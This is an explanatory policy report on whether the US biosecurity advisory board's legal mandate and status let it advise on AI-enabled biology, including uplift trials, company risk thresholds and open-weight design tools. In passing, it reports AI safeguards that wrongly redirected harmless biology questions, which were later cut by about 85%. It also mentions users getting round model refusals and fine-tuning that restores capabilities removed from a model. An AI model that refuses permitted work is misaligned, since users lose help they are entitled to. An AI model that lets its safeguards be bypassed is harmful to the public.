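# Can the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity Advise on AI-Enabled Biology?

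## What is the board, and what does AI-enabled biology ask of it?

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB, "the board") is a panel of outside experts that advises the United States government on biological research that could cause serious harm through accident or misuse. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, runs it. The board has no laboratories, inspectors or grant money. It answers questions from officials, which for most of its history concerned work with pathogens. In November 2024 the government asked it about AI models, biological datasets and computer-based research. As of 1 September 2026, the board's official page listed no report on the subject.

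The Department of Health and Human Services created the board in 2004. Letters containing anthrax had killed five people in the United States in 2001, and scientists were arguing over whether journals should publish experiments that might help an attacker. In *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a National Research Council committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink proposed that scientists and their institutions do most of the reviewing themselves, with a national board to guide them.

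### How the board works

The board advises the Secretary of Health and Human Services, the Director of NIH and other relevant departments, according to its charter on NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* page. The Secretary appoints up to 25 voting members from fields such as microbiology, public health, ethics and national security. Officials from the Departments of Defense, Agriculture and Energy, among others, sit with them but cannot vote.

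The board is legally a federal advisory committee, a group that includes people from outside government and advises federal officials but has no power to decide anything. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) sets rules for these committees' charters, membership balance, open meetings and public records. A regulator, by contrast, can write binding rules, refuse a licence, inspect a site and punish a breach. American biology has little such regulation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, no overarching federal law on biosafety and biosecurity carries enforceable penalties beyond those of the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers only certain agents and toxins. Even if the board voted unanimously against an experiment, the laboratory could legally continue unless an agency acted.

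The board's work begins with a charge, a formal written request for advice on a stated question. An NIH employee, the Designated Federal Officer, calls the meetings and approves the agendas, and may set up a working group to gather evidence and draft an answer. The full board must normally deliberate on the draft, usually in public, before the finished report goes to the government, which may adopt it, rewrite it or not act on it. The board's March 2023 report on risky pathogen research fared fairly well, as the White House adopted parts of it in a new policy in May 2024. Officials replaced that policy in July 2026.

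### Dual use, and four kinds of technology

Most of the board's work concerns dual use research, which can serve both good and harmful ends. For example, a laboratory might map which changes in a virus help it evade the antibodies that a vaccine produces. Vaccine makers need that map to keep their vaccine working, but someone could also use it to make the vaccine fail. Much of biology is dual use in this broad sense, so US policy has concentrated on dual use research of concern, whose results others could readily misuse to cause serious harm.

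AI-enabled biology is biological research or engineering in which AI models do part of the prediction, design, planning or experimentation. It gives advisers new things to consider, including computer files that a laboratory inspection would not find.

General-purpose language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, learn mainly from text. Biologists use them to find and combine papers, plan experiments and work out why an experiment failed. The developer often runs the model on its own computers, so it can test the model before release and control who uses it for what. Both are policy questions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes an example of access control. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone may use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Safeguards also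 hinder harmless work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut by about 85% the cases in which a biology question sent the user to a weaker model. The company expected the change to help people with everyday matters such as reading their laboratory results. Outside advice would be useful on how many such people it is worth inconveniencing to stop one dangerous request.

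Biological design tools learn from biological data to predict or propose proteins, genomes or other biological parts. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, and Evo 2 generates long stretches of DNA. Many developers publish the weights of such tools, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a survey that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Its compilers examined 57 leading tools closely and found that 61.5% of those they classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. For these tools the main policy question is whether to release the weights at all, since nobody can recall them afterwards. Precautions during training offer only limited protection. Evo 2's developers left viruses that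 infect people out of its training data, but other researchers later restored a modest part of the missing ability by training the published model further.

Somebody has to say which AI training data the government should pay to collect and which of those data it should publish. AlphaFold's developers could build it because laboratories had spent decades depositing protein structures in a public archive, and the model learned from about 200,000 of them. Data that link a virus's genetic sequence to its behaviour in a host are much scarcer. The National Academies is a private institution that Congress chartered to advise the nation on science. Its 2025 report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, treats new data as the earliest sign of a new AI capability and recommends an "if-then" strategy, in which officials watch for a capability once someone assembles a dataset that makes it possible.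 The report also urges federal agencies to pay for large, public, AI-ready biological datasets. Both recommendations are sensible, but they conflict wherever the most useful data are also the most sensitive.

Automated laboratories, which run experiments with little or no human participation, matter because many plans still fail at the hands-on stage. Chan and colleagues describe laboratory tests in which an OpenAI model wrote the instructions for a liquid-handling robot, and the robot assembled DNA with the expected sequence. The policy questions are who may order experiments from such a facility, what checks it should make, and whether public funders should require them.

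Federal rules leave much of this open. On 5 November 2026 the White House told recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, who check both the customer and the sequence. The Congressional Research Service points out that those duties fall on suppliers and customers, not necessarily on developers of design tools. The July 2026 policy on high-risk research covers work that starts on a computer if the researchers plan to make a dangerous organism from the result, but it does not prohibit purely computational research unless a country or other entity of concern takes part. Congress has passed no law that gives an agency broad authority over AI in biology. Decisions about testing, weights and datasets therefore rest largely with developers, funders and journals, who would benefit from good advice.

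### What the tools can and cannot do

The National Academies' committee considered three design problems, each harder than the last. AI tools could already design simple biomolecules, including toxins, although the committee expected any resulting threat to stay local. For the second problem, making an existing pathogen more harmful, the tools might predict particular features related to virulence, but the data were limited and noisy. No available tool could design a virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one to do so.

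These limits come partly from the biology. Scientists can measure a protein's shape directly, whereas a trait such as transmissibility depends on many parts of a virus and on its host. The National Academies committee gave the example of a virus family that cannot copy itself unaided and that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. Although data on this family are comparatively plentiful, researchers who want to redirect such a virus to a different type of cell still have to generate many candidates and test them in successive rounds. Physical production was another bottleneck that better design software would not remove, and the committee listed improved automated laboratories among the developments to watch.

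Part of this assessment is already out of date. Researchers have used Evo and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the resulting phages were viable in the laboratory. The designers started from a well-studied phage, and a later analysis cited by Chan and colleagues found that the working genomes stayed close to known ones. No published study has yet reported a new human pathogen designed by AI and validated in the laboratory. But in one of the committee's if-then examples, officials were to assess the risk of weapons development if a model could predictably generate a new virus able to copy itself. Specialists could reasonably disagree about whether the 16 phages meet that condition, and the government would be better off hearing their arguments than leaving the question to whichever office happens to notice it.

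A design is of little use to someone who cannot carry out the laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much language models help novices with that work. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked without human guidance in a fully equipped laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together imitated the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a gene-therapy virus as a safe stand-in. The models ran without their usual safety filters.

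Four people in the language-model group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The language-model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a participant with a model was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

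The trial is the best public evidence of its kind, but it supports only a modest conclusion. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also gave participants their materials and laboratory, which an attacker would have to obtain, so it may overstate an attacker's chances. But it tested models from mid-2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

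The help is clearer on computer-based tasks. Chan and colleagues report a 2026 study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone. They conclude that "uplift", the extra ability that a tool gives its user, so far affects digital work more than physical work. They also cite an analysis arguing that trials such as Hong's understate the danger, because hands-on skill is less of a barrier than people suppose. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that compared how well two models helped novices write a laboratory plan. The company found no material uplift from either, but the sample was small, one participant's result was an outlier, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory.

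AI companies also test their models against thresholds they write themselves. A model reaches Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to produce and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon. As a precaution, Anthropic treated its strongest models throughout 2026 as having reached CB-1, but it judged that none had reached CB-2. In June, it called its decision on Claude Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

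The evidence behind the September decision on Mythos 5.1 was mixed. Testers found that the model produced few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and often made errors that only experts caught. Yet in a defensive exercise about a crop disease, graders could not reliably tell the plans of generalist biologists from those of specialists when both groups had the model's help. The same decision followed for Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but wanted to know what score would have crossed the threshold and doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

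The highest level of concern OpenAI has assigned so far is "High". In 2025 it applied that level to *ChatGPT agent* in biology and chemistry as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. TokenFeed's *OpenAI's fastest model is now a biosecurity concern*, an anonymous news item, reports that in 2026 the company extended the rating to GPT-5.5 Instant, a model built for speed. These ratings are useful warnings, but they rest on different definitions, and in each case the company that sells the model chose the rating.

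### Five tests for an adviser

A body that advises on AI-enabled biology needs a mandate, independence, expertise, speed and access to information, and strength in one does not make up for the lack of another.

- Mandate. The law and the government's request have to allow the board to take up the subject. If they do not, the question may never reach it, and officials can set aside even an excellent report as outside its business.
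- Independence. Members have to be free to reach and publish conclusions that would displease the officials who appoint them or the companies and laboratories with a stake in the answer. Without that freedom, nobody can tell whether a reassuring report reflects the evidence or the wishes of its sponsors.
- Expertise. The board needs people who understand pathogens and people who understand models. Virologists on their own might not know how easily further training can undo a precaution, and AI engineers on their own might mistake a high test score for skill at the bench.
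- Speed. Advice has to arrive before the decision it concerns. A warning about a model's weights is worth little once the developer has published them, and a finding about the models of mid-2025 may be a poor guide to those of late 2026.
- Access to information. The board has to see what the decision turns on, which may include unpublished test results, intelligence, or details too dangerous to print. When an outside group examined Anthropic's September decision in MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, it had to work from the public evidence. An advisory board in the same position could comment on a company's reasoning but could not check the results behind it.

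## What was the board asked to do about AI in 2024, and what came of it?

The request arose from a gap in the rules for laboratory research. In May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024), which drew on the board's report of the year before. Researchers who wanted federal money for certain risky work with pathogens or toxins had to assess the dangers, and the funding agency had to approve a plan for reducing them. These requirements did not cover in silico research, which is done by computer with no living material. OSTP only encouraged institutions to review such research, whoever paid for it, if it could produce a model that directly enabled the design of a new biological agent or toxin, or of a "pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential". That term covers a potential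 pandemic pathogen made more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity.

In workshop slides titled *Navigating the Benefits and Risks of Publishing Studies of In Silico Modeling*, the ethicist Alex John London (2025) quotes the accompanying guidance. The quoted text shows that OSTP had in mind tools that predict which genetic changes would make such a pathogen more dangerous or help it escape antibodies. Developers could respond to the risk by publishing all, part or none of their work. But OSTP conceded that best practices were still under development, so a university committee had little direction on how to follow the advice.

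Six months later NIH asked the board to define those practices. In the AI charge, which it posted on the board's page, NIH asked for ways to identify and reduce the risks of in silico research, computational models and datasets "in life sciences settings" while keeping as much of the benefit as possible. NIH kept the 2024 policy's concern with models that directly enable a dangerous design, and told the board to consider properties such as survival in the environment and difficulty of detection as well as virulence and spread. It then set out seven tasks.

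### Which tasks concerned research, and which concerned AI companies

Three of the tasks mainly concern scientists, their institutions and the places where they publish. The board was to find clear criteria for weighing the risks and benefits of published in silico work, and ways to limit information hazards, which arise when true information reaches people who could use it to do harm. Suppose a paper ranks the mutations that a model predicts will help a virus evade a vaccine. Nobody has made the virus, and the ranking may be wrong. Useful criteria would have to help an editor decide how much weight to give an untested prediction.

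A related task was to advise on sharing results and datasets in journals, preprints and online repositories. This included decisions about releasing models and about "structured access", in which a developer hosts a model and lets approved people use it without giving them the weights. Journal editors are badly placed to make these decisions alone, because a model may have been online for months before a manuscript describing it reaches them. London's slides list data repositories, code-sharing sites and finished applications alongside journals, and London points out that companies may build applications without publishing anything. NIH also wanted the board to advise on educating scientists and helping institutions notice and manage misuse risks.

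Three other tasks are mainly relevant to commercial AI products, although a university laboratory that builds a model could also use the answers. One was to propose ways of testing how capable AI models are of helping with specific dual-use biology tasks, and how inclined they are to do so. A model may be able to solve a problem in virus design but refuse to, and a user may then find a way round the refusal. Counting only refusals would therefore not measure what the model can do, and testing it only with the safeguards switched off would not show how it behaves when customers use it.

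The board was also asked to build on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, and to consider how to apply it to the development and release of biological models, datasets and research results. NIH gave as its example NIST AI 800-1, a draft on the misuse of foundation models, which are large models that can serve many purposes. The draft came from what was then the US AI Safety Institute and is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Applying such guidance to biology is difficult because developers of biological tools often publish their models' weights and so lose control of them. NIST AI 800-1 was also only an initial public draft, which NIST might still change.

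The last commercial task concerned models already in use. NIH mentioned safeguards in the API, the interface through which other software sends requests to a model, and "Know Your Customer" checks like those used in banking. A developer might require customers to prove that they work for a real laboratory before they can use the most sensitive functions, and might monitor requests for suspicious patterns. NIH wanted to disrupt legitimate users as little as possible. Such measures do little to safeguard an open biological design tool.

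The remaining task, choosing precautions in proportion to a model's or dataset's risks and benefits, applies to everybody. The board's judgement would have mattered most here, because the task includes deciding how much harmless work to hinder in order to block dangerous requests.

The government has much more control over universities than over AI companies because it can attach conditions to research grants, as the 2024 policy did. A company that takes no federal research money has little reason to care about those conditions. The government could have added good advice on publishing datasets directly to its rules for funded research, but acting on advice about customer checks would have required willing companies, another agency or an act of Congress.

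### A one-hour meeting, a new chair and a working group

The board received the charge on 21 November 2024, at a one-hour online meeting, its first since January 2023. NIH's *NSABB Meeting Agenda* (2024) allotted 25 minutes to opening remarks by officials from the White House and the health department, 15 minutes for two NIH officials to present the charge, and 15 minutes for the board to discuss it and agree on next steps. That left the board about two minutes for each task in the charge, so it could do little more than begin discussing them.

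NIH announced the meeting in the Federal Register's *Office of the Secretary; Notice of Meeting* (2024) only eight days ahead, though agencies normally give at least 15 days' notice. In it, NIH described the charge as vitally important and said that people with the necessary expertise would be unavailable on another date. The notice is dated 7 November, two days after Donald Trump won the presidential election. NIH did not mention the election, and scheduling may well have been the whole reason for the short notice. But because of the election, any answer from the board would go to a new administration that had not asked the question.

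On 7 January 2025, less than two weeks before the new administration took office, the Department of Health and Human Services named Rachel Levinson to succeed Gerald Parker of Texas A&M University as the board's chair. Levinson worked on research strategy at Arizona State University and had earlier been OSTP's assistant director for life sciences. In the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Department of Health and Human Services Names Rachel Levinson as Chair* (2025), she described the task as developing "a roadmap related to the rapid advance of artificial intelligence" and its uses in the life sciences. She looked forward to learning from experts in AI, computational biology, virology and other fields. A roadmap suggests something wider than the charge, which concentrates on misuse and how to prevent it. She gave no outline or date for a report.

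NIH did form a group to do the work. NIH's *Working Group on in silico Research and Computational Models Roster* (2025), dated that January, lists twelve members. Levinson co-chaired the group with Sarah Carter, a science policy consultant. The other ten included London; two computer scientists, Su-In Lee and T. M. Murali; and Newton Wahome, who led AI work at the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccines.

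### The record since January 2025

The roster is the last public record of the working group, and no draft, evidence session or interim finding has come to light. The National Academies took up one part of the charge at a workshop on 3 and 4 April 2025 about the benefits and risks of publishing in silico research. The National Science Foundation paid for the workshop, and London co-chaired it. The organisers concentrated on what happens once a project has something to share, and set aside the oversight of laboratory work. Much like NIH, they said that existing policies dealt mainly with physical experiments and gave little help in judging a computational study. Journal editors, scientists and companies took part, but the workshop produced a summary of what participants said, which could not replace a report from the board.

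As of 1 September 2026, NIH's page for the board showed no meeting after November 2024 and no report after March 2023, but still listed the AI charge under current working group activities. Five voting members remained out of a possible 25, and only two of them, Levinson and the bioengineer Karmella Haynes, had been on the working group's roster.

It seems unlikely that the board met without the official page recording it. Someone had edited the page since January 2025. It gives Levinson and Haynes newer job titles than the working group's roster does, and its government representatives include Jeffery Taubenberger as acting director of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, a post he took up in 2025. FACA also requires public notice of meetings, even closed ones. The working group, however, could have continued in private for a time.

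It is unclear whether the board's charter is still in force. The version on NIH's page, dated 7 April 2024, appears to have expired on 7 April 2026, because it lasts two years from filing unless the department renews it. Nearly five months after that date, NIH had not posted a new one. The department may have renewed the charter without updating the page, because agencies also file charters in a government-wide committee database.

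The lack of a renewal notice for the biosecurity board is weak evidence that NIH dropped it, even though notices appeared for other NIH committees. The Federal Register's *Office of the Director, Notice of Charter Renewal* (2026) records that NIH renewed the charter of a cancer research committee from 14 April 2026, and a Federal Register notice with the same title announced a renewal for the advisory board of NIH's Fogarty International Center that August. But the August notice follows a procedure for committees that an agency creates at its own discretion, and Congress requires the biosecurity board by law.

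Even if the charter did lapse, the board would still legally exist. The U.S. Code's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity* section shows that the board's founding provision was still in force in January 2026. Under FACA, a committee that Congress has created cannot act without a current charter, but the department can file a new one at any time.

Neither NIH nor the department appears to have publicly explained the silence, or announced that it has closed the board, withdrawn the charge or appointed new voting members. The department has continued to recruit for a separate panel with a confusingly similar name, which advises on preparedness for biological and other threats. *Apply To Become a Part of the National Biodefense Science Board (NBSB)* (2026), from ASPR, the department's emergency preparedness office, invited applications between 22 October and 22 November 2026. The invitation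 does not concern the AI charge, but it makes it less likely that the silence reflects a general retreat from outside advice on biodefence.

### How the policy behind the charge disappeared

A more likely explanation is that the policy the charge was supposed to support collapsed. NIH had framed its request "in line with the scope and goals" of the 2024 policy, whose requirements were to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which gave OSTP 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The two sets of rules then applied together for a time, and the University of Georgia's information sheet for researchers, *Dual Use Research of Concern, Pathogens with Pandemic Potential*, covers both.

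The order is about gain-of-function research, which gives a biological agent new or stronger properties. It defines a "dangerous" class of such work by outcomes such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment. Agencies were directed to suspend federal funding for that class until the new policy was ready. The president wanted stronger "top-down independent oversight" and penalties including the loss of federal life-science grants for up to five years. The order does not mention AI, computational models or the board, so it gave officials no instruction to consult the board or disband it.

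The board's advice could have helped in July 2025, when NIH suspended funding for 40 experiments. According to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025), critics of gain-of-function research were among those who objected, because the list included work on bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public but almost no work on viruses. Telling dangerous experiments from routine ones was traditionally the board's job, yet NIH's page shows no meeting on the subject.

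The 120 days ended on 2 September 2025. The replacement policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months later. It bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and for life-science research involving countries or foreign entities of concern. A new independent review body will examine proposals that might be barred. The policy does not mention the board or give it a role.

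The 2026 policy separates computer work from laboratory work more sharply than its predecessor did. Its ban does not apply to purely computational research, even when scientists use models to design new biological agents, unless an entity of concern takes part. The policy has OSTP's interagency group on AI in biology monitor advances, but gives it no stated power to review projects. Nextgov's news report *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* overstates this role by describing a new oversight body that will review the use of AI in biology.

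Suppose a university team trains a model to predict which mutations would let a pandemic virus escape antibodies, and wants to publish the weights. Under the 2024 policy, nobody could have required a special review, but the government's guidance described almost exactly this kind of tool and encouraged the university to assess it before release. The 2026 policy drops that encouragement. The team must still check its project against the government's definitions, as all life-science researchers at federally funded institutions must, but the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research covers research "with a biological agent", and the team has only software. The new restrictions would apply fully only if the team proposed to build the predicted viruses.

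One argument for drawing the line there is that a design harms nobody until someone makes it. Another is that a ban on computational work would also stop a great deal of ordinary vaccine and drug research. The policy does address information in part, listing an information hazard among the possible consequences of research and suggesting that journals consider extra review for potentially dangerous gain-of-function papers. But a model or dataset that never involves a risky experiment can be released without any of these checks, and NIH had asked the board to address that problem.

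Six weeks after the 2026 policy appeared, NIH still presented the board's charge in its original wording, which was tied to a policy that no longer existed. Several tasks would need little change, because testing a model's abilities or checking its customers does not depend on how the government classifies experiments. But the board could not do everything as written. NIH had asked it to look for in silico experiments that met the 2024 definition of dual use research of concern, and the government has not replaced that definition with one that fits work done entirely on a computer.

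## Does the board's legal mandate cover AI models?

If NIH removed the outdated definition from the AI charge, the charge would still have to fit the board's legal mandate. Congress set that mandate on 29 December 2022, about a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and did not mention AI. The Secretary of Health and Human Services did not mention it in the 2024 charter either. Whether the board may advise on a particular model therefore depends on a few general terms, especially "biomedical research".

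### The wording of the statute and the charter

The statute is section 283r of title 42 of the U.S. Code. It requires the board to give relevant federal departments technical advice on "biosafety and biosecurity oversight of biomedical research". Biosafety is mainly about preventing accidents, and biosecurity about preventing theft and misuse. After the word "including", Congress named two kinds of work: overseeing dual use research that the government conducts or supports, and some older duties concerning laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens. The 2024 charter, which NIH posts on the board's page, repeats this and adds a sentence about directions from the Secretary. Together the two documents offer three possible grounds for taking up a question about AI:

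- Federal support: the board may advise on the oversight of dual use biomedical research that the government carries out or helps pay for.
- Biomedical research in general: the board may advise on the safety and security oversight of biomedical research, whoever pays for it.
- The Secretary's direction: the board will address other issues "related to biosafety and biosecurity oversight of biomedical research" if the Secretary directs it to.

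The board's mandate is clearest for federally supported research, because Congress named it explicitly. Congress also told the board to consider the "public availability of information" when it reviews policies for such research. That phrase fits AI well, since a decision to publish a model's weights or a dataset affects what information the public can have.

The board's authority to advise on research without federal funding is less obvious. Lawyers usually read "including" as introducing examples, so the reference to federal support should not limit the general words before it. But the example may show what Congress had in mind, and the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research* gives that view some support by describing the board as a tool for assessing the risks of federally funded life-science research. However, the board's older laboratory duties include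 evaluating, when the Secretary asks, whether the country has enough maximum-containment laboratories "nationwide", which it could hardly do if it had to ignore private ones. The funding limit is therefore better read as applying only to the example in which Congress wrote it.

The word "biomedical" is harder to interpret, because Congress did not define it in the section. In the 2026 policy, the U.S. government defines life sciences research as the study or use of living organisms, viruses or their products, and lists biomedical research as one part of it, alongside biotechnology, genomics and bioinformatics. If "biomedical" is that narrow, models that design enzymes for washing powder or predict crop diseases may fall outside the board's mandate. Congress has used broader language for another panel. According to ASPR, the National Biodefense Science Board advises on advances in "biological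 and life sciences, biotechnology, and genetic engineering" as they relate to biological and other threats.

Other evidence supports a wider meaning. Congress gave the Department of Agriculture a guaranteed seat on the biosecurity board, and the charter lists plant health and food production among the fields members may come from. Those choices would be odd if the board could consider only human medicine. A definition that officials wrote in 2026 also cannot settle what Congress meant in 2022. The question remains open, but it matters mainly for models with no connection to health.

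A direction from the Secretary might oblige the board to take up a question, but it cannot widen the subjects on which the board may advise. HHS's *Charter National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity* (2016) allowed the Secretary to give the board "any other issues", so the Secretary could have asked it about chatbots. The 2024 version confines the Secretary to the oversight of biomedical research, on which the board may advise anyway. NIH's page also does not show that the Secretary personally directed the AI charge.

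The statute also allows the board to consider "new technologies and scientific advancements", but only as ways of making research safer. The board could use this passage to recommend AI software that spots suspicious DNA orders. It would need one of the other grounds to discuss the dangers of AI itself.

### Five test cases

The table applies each ground to an example. Its answers are interpretations of the mandate's wording, because NIH does not appear to have published a legal analysis.

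| Example | Federal support | Biomedical research in general | The Secretary's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-design model built on an NIH grant | Yes, if the work is dual use | Yes | Yes, but unnecessary |
| Company's general-purpose chatbot | No | Only its use in biomedical research, on a cautious reading | Same limit |
| Open-weight genome model with mixed funding | Probably | Yes, if the work is biomedical | Same condition |
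| Private automated laboratory | Only for federally funded experiments | Yes, for biomedical experiments | Same condition |
| Pathogen dataset in a federal repository | Probably | Yes for human pathogens, less certain for crop pathogens | Same condition |

If a university laboratory uses an NIH grant to build a model that proposes proteins for new medicines, the work is federally funded research with a medical purpose. The only doubt is whether it is dual use, which it may well be if the model can also propose toxins. If the scientists later found a company and retrain the model with investors' money, federal support becomes a weaker basis for the board to advise on the work, but the board could still advise on it as biomedical research.

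The chatbot is the most difficult case. A company trains it on general text with private money and sells it to lawyers, students and biologists. Most of what these customers do is unrelated to biomedical research. The board could certainly advise on how scientists use the chatbot, for example on whether NIH should allow its grantees to plan pathogen experiments with a model that lacks safeguards. But much of the public worry is about someone at home asking the chatbot for help with a weapon, which is not biomedical research in any ordinary sense.

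A defender of the board could argue that the chatbot gives attackers access to the results of biomedical research, and that preventing this is part of biosecurity. The 2026 policy partly supports this argument, because it defines biosecurity to include protecting critical biological information as well as pathogens. But Congress wrote about overseeing research, and a rule on who may buy a chatbot is closer to product safety. The argument is reasonable, but a cautious government lawyer could reject it.

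Congress set no minimum share of federal funding, so a grant that pays for part of the genome model would probably count as federal support. For example, a foundation might pay for most of the project while a federal grant covers two salaries and a chip company donates computing time. If the developers then publish the weights and a stranger retrains the model without any public money, the stranger's project does not have federal support. But the board could have advised on the original decision to publish, including the risk of such retraining.

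The Federal Register's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024), a request for information, includes "autonomous experimental platforms" in its examples of such models, along with protein design tools and genome assembly tools. A private automated laboratory fits the board's mandate more easily than a chatbot does. A robot that grows human cells for a drug company is doing biomedical research, and accidents there are an ordinary biosafety matter. Whether the work has federal support, however, depends on the customer, because the same robot could run both grant-funded and privately funded experiments.

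The dataset could be a federal archive of viral genetic sequences and measurements of how well each virus infects human cells. Storing data is not quite the same as conducting research, so there is a little doubt about whether the federal-support ground applies. But the government runs the archive, and Congress told the board to consider the public availability of information. The board should therefore be able to advise on who gets access, even if a private laboratory supplied the measurements.

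### Is the mandate too narrow?

Critics can fairly say that this mandate suits an earlier period, when the government funded much of the work it worried about. The companies behind the leading chatbots do not depend on NIH grants, and their products are not mainly for biomedical research. The board's authority is clearest for federally supported research, so it would be less clear for the most capable models, which are developed elsewhere. Two works on laboratory research describe a similar problem. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that oversight works mainly through federal funding, so the government may neither control nor know about other research. *Establishing a national biosafety and biosecurity agency for the United States* calls the exclusion of almost all private-sector work from dual-use oversight "an increasingly large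 loophole".

Both works, however, address whom the government can oversee, not what an adviser may discuss. If a regulator exceeds its statute by giving a company an order, the company can sue, and a court may cancel the order. Nobody has to obey the board, so if it recommended that every chatbot company check its customers, it is hard to see who would have grounds to sue. An adviser can therefore work with a vaguer mandate than a regulator can.

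The board has also advised on people and companies outside federally funded research. Relman's *Consideration of Advances in Synthetic Biology* lists its recommendation that the government develop standards, including screening, for suppliers of made-to-order DNA. The board also wanted oversight to extend "beyond the boundaries of life sciences and academia". NSABB (2011) dealt with scientists from other disciplines and with amateur biologists, who seldom have federal grants.

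In its January 2023 draft recommendations (NSABB, 2023), the board advised against requiring dual-use review of modelling and other computer-based (in silico) research "at this time", but called for continued assessment of the risks. The board evidently thought it could have recommended requiring such review.

The AI charge went further because it covered safeguards and customer checks for models already in use. NIH believed it was allowed to ask the board about these, and its Federal Register meeting notice described the charge as "in keeping with the committee's charter". The charter lets NIH create working groups only for functions within the board's jurisdiction, and NIH created one for in silico research and computational models.

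These precedents are useful but not conclusive. The 2022 statute postponed the board's new duties until the board had finished its existing work, which ended with the March 2023 report. All the earlier advice therefore came before the current mandate applied, and the AI charge appears to be the first request under the new wording. NIH's statement about the charter is one phrase in a meeting notice, with no reasoning. Other officials could read the same words more narrowly without overturning any formal ruling.

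However, the critics' argument casts doubt only on the board's authority to advise on consumer products used by people who are not researchers. Most of the board's AI charge does not depend on that authority. The board can advise on publishing computational studies, releasing datasets, training scientists and testing what models can do in dual-use biology, because all of these bear on how the government oversees biomedical research.

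The board could remove some of the remaining doubt by wording its recommendations carefully. The statute has the board advise federal departments, so it need not address companies. It could recommend that NIH let grantees use the most sensitive biology functions only from developers that check their customers, instead of recommending the checks to developers directly. That advice would concern federally supported research, but it would give companies a commercial reason to introduce checks.

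Some recommendations would have to go to the Department of Commerce, which houses CAISI. Commerce is surely a "relevant" department for this purpose, but it is not among the eight federal bodies that Congress guaranteed a seat on the board, and NIH's list of government representatives includes nobody from Commerce.

### What the government could do with the advice

The board's permission to advise does not give any official the power to carry out its advice. The government relies mainly on funding conditions, such as those in the 2024 policy. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2023) explains that the law requires some kinds of oversight, while other kinds are guidance that becomes mandatory only when the government funds the research. According to the report, it is uncertain how much private research an expanded system would cover.

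Funding conditions can be severe. Under the 2026 policy, recipients must confirm that their compliance matters to the government's decision to pay them. The wording refers to the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue over false statements made to obtain its money. The policy also includes the funding bans of up to five years that the president requested.

The conditions also require an institution that takes any federal life-science money to report every year on any dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function work it does with other funding. The policy counts corporations as research institutions, so a biotechnology company with one federal life-science grant could have to report on experiments its investors fund.

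A company with no federal funding has no such duty. The government "strongly" encourages it to set up equivalent oversight if it does the kinds of research the policy covers, and warns that failing to do so may affect its future eligibility for federal funds and contracts. That warning matters mainly to companies that hope to sell to the government.

The policy acknowledges the gap in its first footnote, which states that "additional statutory action is required" to stop all American entities from conducting or funding any dangerous gain-of-function research. It leaves further measures, including those for privately funded research, to an interagency working group. The footnote concerns experiments with biological agents, which the government at least refuses to fund. The government has even less control over AI models, because the policy's ban excludes most purely computational work and,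 as the Congressional Research Service notes, no broad federal law covers AI in biology. Narrower laws such as export controls still apply.

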